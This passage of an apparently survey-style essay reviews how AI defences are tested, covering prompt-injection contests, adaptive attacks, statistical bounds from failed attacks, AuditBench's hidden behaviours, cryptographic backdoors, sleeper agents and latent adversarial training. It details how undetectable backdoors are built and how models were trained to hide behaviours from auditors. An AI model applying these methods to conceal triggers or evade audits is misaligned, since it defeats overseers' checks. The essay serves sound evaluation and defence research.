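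The complete PIPETTE system also trains the defending agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request, and rewards individual words as well as the final outcome. On Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks then succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. He et al. tested three other models against the two attacks that revise their text. The better attack succeeded on between 2.5% and 10% of the 40 tasks.

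A stronger attacker might do much better. Both attacks used a language model with only 4 billion parameters, and neither had any information about PIPETTE. One was a version of the search that Nasr and colleagues had used. It succeeded on 5 of the 40 tasks against a Llama-3.1-8B agent with MetaSecAlign's training, the defence against which Nasr and colleagues had reached a 96% success rate. This test gives little evidence that the defence is strong, because the same search succeeded on only 7 tasks against the agent with no defence.

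PIPETTE also trains its attacker only against the original agent, so it does not search for weaknesses that appear after the defender is trained. In Go, attackers began winning again after training against the updated program. He and colleagues leave further rounds of training to future work.

### Old attacks against new models

Replaying known attacks takes little effort and is easy to repeat, so developers often test new models that way. A public competition shows how misleading the results can be. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attack counted as a success if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

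Every model failed in some scenarios. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

Afterwards, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. None of the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. A developer who had tested Opus with only those 276 attacks would have found no weakness, even though people writing new attacks for it had broken over a third of the scenarios.

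Attacks transferred much better from Opus to other models. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to beat a well-defended model, and that other models share this weakness. Replaying attacks is therefore a much harder test if the attacks have already beaten a model at least as robust as the one being tested. Developers of the most robust model have no equally robust model to take attacks from, so they need people or programs to attack theirs directly.

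Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, published 95 of the attacks on Qwen, choosing ones that had failed against every closed model in the study. This limits misuse, but it also means any of those closed models would pass a test based on the public set.

An attack that has worked on a model can fail when repeated, since the model may respond differently each time. At least half of the attacks that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, so a single failed replay doesn't show that an attack has stopped working.

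The participants had several advantages that real attackers would usually lack. They could see the whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked developers to switch off additional filters, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks. But successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the participants were not running out of attacks when the contest ended.

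Because fixed collections go out of date, the organisers planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a separate contest in which people attack agents inside the software customers use.

### Raising the cost of an attack

A defence can be useful even if a determined attacker eventually gets past it. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attack existed, not how many resources it would take. Most real attackers have limited time and money, and many will move on to an easier target.

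The competition gives a rough idea of the difference that a better defence makes. At 0.5% per attempt, a successful attack on Opus took about 200 attempts on average. At 8.5%, one on Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 12. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, costs $c$ and brings in $g$ when it works, attacking pays on average only when

$$p\,g > c.$$

Suppose a successful attack is worth $1,000. Attacking the weaker model is profitable if each attempt costs less than $85, while for the stronger model the limit is $5. Sending another email costs far less than $5. But a failed attempt may alert the victim or get the attacker's account blocked, and outside a competition, attackers often can't see how the agent responded. A defence that makes an attacker try 200 times therefore works best alongside a system that can detect the attack within the first 20 attempts.

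Results from He and colleagues support the same argument. With about 250 attempts per task, the stronger of their two searches broke GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 37 of 40 tasks before PIPETTE's training and on only 4 after it. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors help block unsophisticated attacks, even though their own attacks got past every detector they tested.

The weakness of this argument is that attackers can reuse each other's work. One participant in the competition found a template that, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once one attacker has found such a template, everyone else can copy it, as human players copied the ring attack in Go.

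The effort needed for an attack can also fall suddenly. The defences with obfuscated gradients seemed hard to attack until Athalye and colleagues published general ways around them. Cryptographers also rely on attacks being hard, but they aim for attacks to require far more computation than any existing computer can do, and they base their estimates on mathematical problems that people have tried to solve for decades. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a trained language model. Nasr and colleagues argue that if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break a defence in a day, it doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

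## How much can a record of failed attacks establish?

Developers can't yet calculate how much computation an attack on a language model would take, but they usually have a log of attacks that failed. If a tester picked those attacks at random, developers can use simple statistics to calculate an upper limit on the breach rate from the log. Attackers don't pick at random, so the limit is much less useful for judging security than for judging ordinary reliability.

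### The rule of three

Suppose a tester picks $N$ emails at random from the assistant's ordinary mail, and none of them makes it leak the password. If each email causes a leak with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad N\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.$$

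For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/N$, which is called the rule of three. After 3,000 clean emails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that ordinary mail causes a leak less than once in 1,000 emails. The tester would need three million clean emails to lower that bound to one in a million.

The bound applies only to ordinary mail, and an attacker's emails aren't a random sample of it. A test on 3,000 random emails would almost certainly miss the once-in-a-billion fault that Carlini and colleagues imagined, but an attacker who found it could exploit it every time.

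A trained attacker's attempts aren't independent. If it sends 3,000 versions of one trick and the trick doesn't work, they all fail together, and the tester learns little more than from a single failure.

The rule can apply to whole attackers, though. Suppose a developer trains ten attackers from different random starting points, and all ten fail. The 95% upper bound on the chance that an eleventh would succeed is $1-0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%. This bound applies only to attackers trained in the same way, so it doesn't cover someone with a better training method.

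### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 in 0.05% of attempts. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. OpenAI reported a success rate under 4% for indirect injections. At 3.8%, 100 independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of at least one success.

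This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. Attempts that rely on the same trick tend to fail together, which makes a breach less likely, while an attacker who learns from each failure makes one more likely.

The success rate in a single scenario can also differ greatly from the average over scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average is again 0.05%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts in every scenario will almost certainly break only the weak one, which is 1% of the scenarios rather than the 39% expected if all had the average rate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain a pattern with the same cause in research on repeated attempts, including jailbreaks. On a single problem, the chance of continued failure shrinks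 exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, it shrinks much more slowly, following a power law, because the success probabilities differ so widely.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repetition. They gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, a judge model rated its replies harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, at least one was judged harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

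These figures depend heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, and its mistakes were independent, then after 10,000 attempts per request it would mark about 63% of requests as broken even for a perfectly safe model. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) compared four models that gave no harmful replies to 100 requests when they always chose the most likely next word. The researchers then followed many likely continuations of each reply and added up the probability of the harmful ones. Without a jailbreak, the total was 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and about fifty times higher, 0.211, for Mistral-7B. With the most effective of 18 known jailbreak templates, Qwen was the more vulnerable of the two, at 0.907 compared with 0.782 for Mistral.

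### Measuring failures too rare to observe

Angell and colleagues also tested a cheaper way to measure rare failures, called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models give a reply $x$, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

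$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it once in ten. Each time the altered model gives that reply, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

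Because the method takes little computation, Angell and colleagues could check how much the wording of a request matters. A language model reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. A very low rate of harmful replies to one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other prompts with the same meaning.

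Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead of its activations and can estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. They chose events whose true probability they could check independently, such as particular words appearing, and used models with at most about 2.6 billion parameters.

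Both methods will usually give too low an estimate if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful reply that the original does produce, much as a measured breach rate is too low when the attacker overlooks an attack. Both also need access to the model's internals and keep the prompt fixed. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid these two restrictions by generating prompts from a distribution they define. They found that the probabilities varied substantially with that distribution, and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

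### Forecasting from a small test

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know what will happen with 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the chance that each test prompt produces a given behaviour. They take the ten prompts with the highest chances and extrapolate to the worst prompt in a larger set. If $Q(n)$ is the chance for the worst of $n$ prompts, they assume that for large $n$

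$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-c},$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants they fit to the test results. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect this form.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a $10^{-6}$ chance of going wrong and the worst of 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance. The tenfold increase in prompts has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, another tenfold increase cuts it to 2.67, a chance of 0.2%, and one more gives 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. Testers could therefore predict a substantial risk even if nothing had gone wrong in the test.

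Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts that ask for instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst chance among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst chance 72% of the time, and was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

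They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets a single reply:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This is the repetition formula with a different rate for each prompt. Its value can be high even when no single $p_i$ is, because many small chances add up.

The forecasts assume that the prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt to the model, and extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues reported accurate forecasts for unseen prompts, but they chose those prompts by randomly dividing their 7,725 rewordings into two groups. Such a split would leave versions of almost every request in both groups, so the test covered new wordings more than new requests. Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that rare failures can become much more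 likely when the inputs change, and an attacker changes them on purpose.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) suggests training a defender to lower its estimated probability of a breach. If the estimate is good, the defender could keep improving after the attacker stops finding breaches, when ordinary adversarial training has little to learn from. The paper argues that stronger worst-case guarantees will require new estimation methods.

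### When the next attacker is stronger

A model may stay in use for years while attackers improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how this affects attack success. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would agree to attack, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human jailbreakers. Panfilov and colleagues recorded what share of 50 harmful requests the best method got the target to answer within 25 attempts.

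They measured general ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores $A$ and the defender $D$, their median fit across targets is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate})=1.73\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(A)-\operatorname{logit}(D)\big]-0.79,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$. For a defender that scores 80%, the formula gives these rates:

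| Attacker's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 65% |

A developer who tested this defender only against the weakest of these attackers would see 8% of attacks succeed and might consider the model fairly safe. The strongest attacker would succeed against the same model on about two-thirds of requests. The lower rows are extrapolations, because the best attacker in the study scored about 62% and outscored only weaker defenders. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

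A curve fitted to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for closed reasoning models that were not used to fit it. But four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, so general ability only partly determines how well a model resists attack.

The bigger problem is that a test score may not measure attacking skill. Panfilov and colleagues used general-purpose models as attackers and warn that specialized training could make a weak model a much stronger attacker. GPT-Red's gains from training suggest that this can happen with language models. The cyclic attacker, which loses to amateurs, shows that it can happen in Go. A defender's lead in general ability therefore lowers the expected risk but doesn't put an upper limit on it.

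### Planting flaws to test the attacker

How much an attacker's failure means depends on how often it would have failed if there had been something to find. Call this miss rate $\beta$, and let $\pi$ be the probability, before the contest, that a breach exists. After the attacker finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{a breach exists})=\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+1-\pi}.$$

If the prior probability $\pi$ that a solution can be breached is 50% and the attacker misses one breach in five, a failed attack lowers that probability to 17%. If the attacker misses nine in ten, the probability is still 47%.

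Testers can estimate $\beta$ by planting flaws and counting how many the attacker finds. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a small program with nine planted vulnerabilities, along with harmless code meant to cause false alarms. Even if an attacker found all nine, its miss rate could still be as high as 28% by the reasoning behind the rule of three, since $1-0.05^{1/9}\approx 0.28$. Some of the paper's measurements are made with hand-built parts of the attack software switched off, because those parts can find flaws that would otherwise be credited to the language model.

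Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test for language models, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An investigating agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. All ten guesses were wrong 64.5% of the time when the agent could only chat, and 42.0% of the time when it had the best additional tool.

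Results varied widely between flaws, which the averages do not show. With chat alone, the agent found a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Giving it summaries of conversations from another auditing tool raised the count for deference to 41 but lowered the count for animal welfare to 37. A miss rate measured on one kind of flaw may therefore be badly wrong for another.

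Sheshadri and colleagues also used adversarial training to teach the models not to confess, using prompts that had previously led them to confess. The models confessed less often and became harder to audit, but they still had the hidden behaviours.

Tests with planted flaws can also give meaningless results. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on keeping records of what AI agents do, withdrew a perfect score for removing secrets from those records because the test scenarios contained no secrets. When a scenario did include a made-up secret, the tool missed it in all ten runs because the secret matched none of the 14 patterns the tool could recognise. A repaired test with 14 planted credentials gave a perfect score again, which is good evidence that the tool removes secrets of those types but very little evidence that it removes others.

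Finding every known flaw doesn't show that no others exist. The attack tool in *AgentXploit* (2026) was searching software for a list of known vulnerabilities when it found eight that weren't on the list.

### What makes an attacker's failure informative?

The strength of a record of failed attacks depends partly on how much compute the attacker used. The cyclic attacker had almost stopped winning against the 2024 version of KataGo until further training made it effective again, so a tester who had stopped earlier would have thought the defence sound. Reports should therefore state how much effort went into the attack, although this can be hard to establish. For human attackers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated total hours from the timing of queries and calibrated the estimate with participants' own reports, which may have overstated their time.

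The attacker's access also affects how much a failed attack establishes, as Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON showed. Failure is stronger evidence that a defence is secure if the attacker knew the defence, could query it freely and could revise its attacks than if it had only a single blind attempt.

Independent origins are harder to judge, but a method from ecology called capture–recapture shows why they matter. Suppose one attacker finds 20 weaknesses, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second attacker found half of the weaknesses on the first's list, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. If both attackers instead come from the same base model and share 14 findings, the same calculation gives a total of about 21, which is how many they have already found. Their shared blind spots lower the estimate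 and make the defender look almost free of undiscovered weaknesses.

How much failed attacks establish also depends on how varied the attacks are. A study by He and colleagues found that a larger collection of attacks didn't reliably train a stronger defender, and a large collection may be just as misleading in a test. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore reports how many vulnerabilities its attacks find, how many kinds of threat they cover, and how new the attacks are.

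Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they haven't seen. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) studies a standard solution, which uses the number of species seen exactly once. If 1,000 successful attacks include 40 techniques that appear only once, there is about a 4% chance that the next successful attack will use a new technique. This assumes that the next attack comes from the same source as the first 1,000.

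According to *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), every species on an island can be observed from the start, but a software defect can be unreachable until someone fixes another one. For example, the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early created a weakness that the original program didn't have.

### Deciding how much risk to accept

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management as eliminating risks or reducing their likelihood and severity to an acceptable level, so it doesn't require proof that nothing can go wrong. An organisation first defines the system's purpose and sets criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how harmful each event is, and reduces the risks that exceed the criteria.

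The company with the email assistant might receive 100,000 ordinary emails a year and accept one accidental leak per decade. That is one leak per million emails, so by the rule of three it needs three million clean tests. It has no comparable calculation for deliberate attacks. It could estimate how often attackers will try and how strong they will be, but both estimates may be out of date within months.

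Ziosi and colleagues say that rapid technical change has left this field without a stable scientific consensus, and that current AI safety practices often don't fit established risk-management frameworks. They also call methods for anticipating misuse immature. The company can still reduce the severity of a breach without knowing its probability. If the password expires after an hour, a leaked copy soon becomes useless, whichever attack obtained it.

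## Are there weaknesses that no contest can be expected to find?

Whoever builds a model can hide a weakness in it that no attacker with realistic computing power will ever find, however well the attacker trains. The company therefore can't rely on a better attacker to find every breach, but it can make a breach less harmful without finding it.

### A trigger that checks a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants the classifier to pass every test but to approve any application that contains certain small changes. Researchers call such a hidden mechanism a backdoor and call an input that activates it a trigger.

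A simple version uses a checksum. The firm divides the list of numbers in an application into $n$ groups and chooses a secret string of $n$ bits, one for each group. The model checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative entries, and if all $n$ results match the secret string, the backdoor overrides the classifier. An application matches by chance with probability $2^{-n}$. For $n=128$, a tester who tried a billion applications a second for a century would have about one chance in $10^{20}$ of triggering the backdoor. The firm can turn any application into a trigger by changing the sign of at most one number in each group, and can choose the answer by changing the sign of one more.

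The drawback for the firm is that anyone who reads the weights can find the secret string. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature, the technique that lets a phone check that an update comes from its manufacturer. The signer has a private key. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use that key to forge one in a feasible time. The model contains only the public key and treats each input as a message $(w,y)$ followed by a possible signature $\sigma$:

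$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the honest classifier and $y$ is a single bit that the firm sets to choose the answer. If the signature has $n$ bits, a trigger differs from the original input in at most $n+1$ positions.

The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, so no efficient tester can find one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved this assumption, but most of modern cryptography relies on it.

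Reading the weights doesn't help an attacker find a trigger. Seeing old triggers doesn't help either, because a signature on one message doesn't help forge a signature on another. In a contest against this model, the defender would have a perfect record even if every input had a breach close by, and the attacker's gap would be as large as possible. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version for image classifiers, though processing the signatures took a lot of extra computation.

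### Hiding the backdoor from someone who reads the weights

An inspector who can't find a trigger might still notice that the network contains a signature checker and reject the network. Hiding the backdoor's existence as well is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues did so for only two simple kinds of network. Each has one hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator. The firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the altered numbers from random ones, but they contain a pattern that the firm can exploit.

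| Backdoor | Which models? | What no efficient tester can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier | Find a trigger, even with the weights | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosine units | Tell the model from a clean one, even with the weights | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer of ReLU units | Tell the model from a clean one, even with the weights | Sparse PCA is hard |

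The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on them. Sparse PCA means finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of the many measurements in noisy data. In the cosine network, the firm creates a trigger by adding a fixed key to the input, so anyone who compares one trigger with the original input can work out the key and reuse it.

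These results have been difficult to extend to the models people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proofs compare the weights with a known random distribution, and nobody knows such a distribution for a pre-trained model. Draguns and colleagues came closer in 2024 with a backdoor they built in a language model. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient attacker can trigger it even with access to the weights, although an inspector may be able to detect it.

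*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers deep networks and makes a stronger claim, that backdoored and clean weights are statistically almost identical. If so, even unlimited computing power would not tell them apart. Clean networks must then almost always contain the same kind of weakness, and the firm has only given itself a key to it, because the weakness's existence depends only on the weights.

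### A robust classifier and its double

Suppose a training method always produced classifiers without a single breach. If someone could plant a fully hidden backdoor in its output, the result would be a second classifier that had a breach near every input, and no efficient test could tell the two apart. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. An efficient verifier that never wrongly certifies a classifier must reject the backdoored one. It must then almost always reject the clean one too, because otherwise its answers would distinguish the two.

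This argument applies only to backdoors that the weights don't reveal. A verifier that reads the weights could still certify a clean classifier and reject one that contains a signature checker. The argument also doesn't apply to complete verifiers, because they may take exponential time.

Training the delivered model further may not help. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the firm can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, to give the same answers but have a gradient of zero for every loss function. Gradient descent on its answers then changes nothing, so ordinary adversarial training would leave the backdoor intact.

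The bank could also use a form of randomised smoothing, which disables triggers that are small compared with the noise, but a firm that knows the noise level can design larger ones. If the firm only provides computing power, the bank could instead demand a proof that it ran the right training program, as long as someone ensures the random numbers are genuine. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open what to do when the bank also needs the firm's expertise.

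### Does someone have to plant the flaw?

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the builder adds the backdoor on purpose. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies a weaker adversary, who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The poisoned examples teach the model a rule for recognising triggers, so training is a method for learning that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the adversary used, drawn from the same distribution, can run the same method and recover the rule about as accurately as the model did. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the model can't learn it either.

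Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the trigger depended on a key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

These results suggest that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic backdoor by accident, since it also learns from examples. But Kaneko's defender already has examples of triggers, while an attacker in a contest starts with none. Suppose the trigger is a random string of 20 letters. A few examples would reveal it, but there are about $2\times10^{28}$ such strings, so nobody will guess it by querying the model. Kaneko points out that the theorem covers recovering the whole rule, not finding a single trigger.

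A breach that no attacker can find does harm only if someone has the key or encounters the trigger by chance. If the trigger is a random string or a signature, that chance is negligible. A company that trains its own email assistant and controls the data therefore faces little risk from such triggers, but a company that buys a model has to trust the supplier.

### Sleeper agents

Some triggers will appear in prompts even if no attacker puts them there. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They trained another version to repeat a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a fixed marker. A developer who tested the first kind of model only with prompts from 2023 would have seen nothing wrong, and the model would have started misbehaving when 2024 began.

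The backdoors persisted through safety training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that adversarial training could even strengthen a backdoor. If none of the attacker's prompts contains the trigger, training does not push the model to change how it responds to the trigger, and the model may learn to react to it more selectively.

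*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect these backdoors by checking whether the meaning of a model's replies has shifted from a baseline. On one sleeper-agent model with 8 billion parameters, the detector caught 85% of the backdoored cases and raised no false alarms. This is weak evidence of how it would do on other models, especially if a builder designed the backdoor to evade it.

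*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method that uses the model's internal activations. On a reconstruction of the model with the fixed marker, the method ranked phrases related to the trigger first, but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. A contest would have scored all these prompts as failed attacks, although an inspector could use them to decide where to look.

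### Attacking the model's internal state

An attacker that can't find the trigger could instead try to reproduce what the trigger does inside the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, credit earlier posts on this idea, including Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training* and Paul Christiano's *Worst-case guarantees*, both from 2019. They split a network into early layers $f$ and later layers $g$, and let the attacker change the numbers that pass between them:

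$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The task is "relaxed" because the attacker doesn't have to find an input that would produce the change to the internal state. Suppose that the later layers behave safely under every change of size up to $\varepsilon$, and that the trigger changes the internal state by no more than that. The model must then behave safely when it meets the trigger, even though nobody knows what the trigger is. In practice, nobody knows whether the trigger's effect stays within $\varepsilon$, and the attack is a gradient search, which may miss the worst change.

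Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models, then trained the models on clean data using ordinary or latent adversarial training. They measured how well each method combined ordinary performance with removal of the backdoors. In an image classifier, latent training improved this measure by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training when the trigger was a small patch, but by only 1.5% more when it was a natural feature of the picture. In a text classifier, the advantage was 1.0%. For Llama-2-7B, a language model, latent training did better with one dataset and worse with another, although the backdoors were the same. Some runs of both methods made the backdoors stronger.

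Sheshadri and colleagues give the attacker a specific goal, such as making the model comply with a harmful request. They trained Llama-3-8B to refuse such requests, with and without attacks on its word embeddings and internal layers. The table shows how often several jailbreaks succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
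| Writing the start of the model's reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers could still jailbreak it by hand, though they found this relatively difficult.

They also report that latent attacks greatly improved the removal of backdoors with unknown triggers, and suggest that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem. That conclusion is too broad, because developers need at least a vague idea of the hidden behaviour to give the attacker a goal. A backdoor that triggers behaviour they haven't thought of could survive.

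### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach and compares it to handwashing, which removes germs you can't see. The approach builds on a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program is meant to multiply whole numbers by 7 and keep only the last six digits. Its supplier has corrupted the answers for 1% of inputs, including the number $x$ that you care about. You pick a random six-digit number $r$, run the program on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtract the second answer from the first, keeping only the last six digits of each sum and difference. If both answers are right, the result is $7x$. Each input is equally likely to be any six-digit number, so the chance that either answer is corrupted is at most 2%, whichever $x$ the supplier targeted. Repeating this with new random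 numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

Randomised smoothing doesn't offer this protection, because it queries the model only near $x$, and the supplier can corrupt that whole neighbourhood so that smoothing also gives the wrong answer.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that related methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a member of a class that includes shallow decision trees. The methods need only query access to the supplied model and assume nothing about it, but they require knowledge of the task. The paper also shows that no method can work without some assumption of this kind. Nobody has described the right reply to an email with such a function, so these methods can't yet protect the assistant. Christiano and colleagues studied a related game between an attacker and a defender in 2024 and found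 that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

### Can a filter catch every harmful output?

Developers who can't rule out hidden breaches might instead check everything that enters and leaves the model. The judge in a contest has a similar task when it decides whether an output was harmful. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can always get this right, because the output may be a computer program. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Only some programs act as malware, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does.

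The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory, inputs and outputs are finite. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is always right. A filter that blocked every program it couldn't prove harmless would be safe, but it would block many useful programs too.

A second argument from Glukhov and colleagues does cover outputs of limited length. A user might ask the model to encode its answer, so that the filter receives only scrambled text. If a text counts as harmful whenever the user might be able to decode it into something harmful, any text might be harmful, and the filter has to block everything or nothing. But a code that turned an arbitrary harmless sentence into dangerous instructions would have to contain most of those instructions already. Glukhov and colleagues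 concede that attackers usually have to choose a code without knowing the output in advance. Ordinary encryption would still work for them, provided the model can carry it out correctly.

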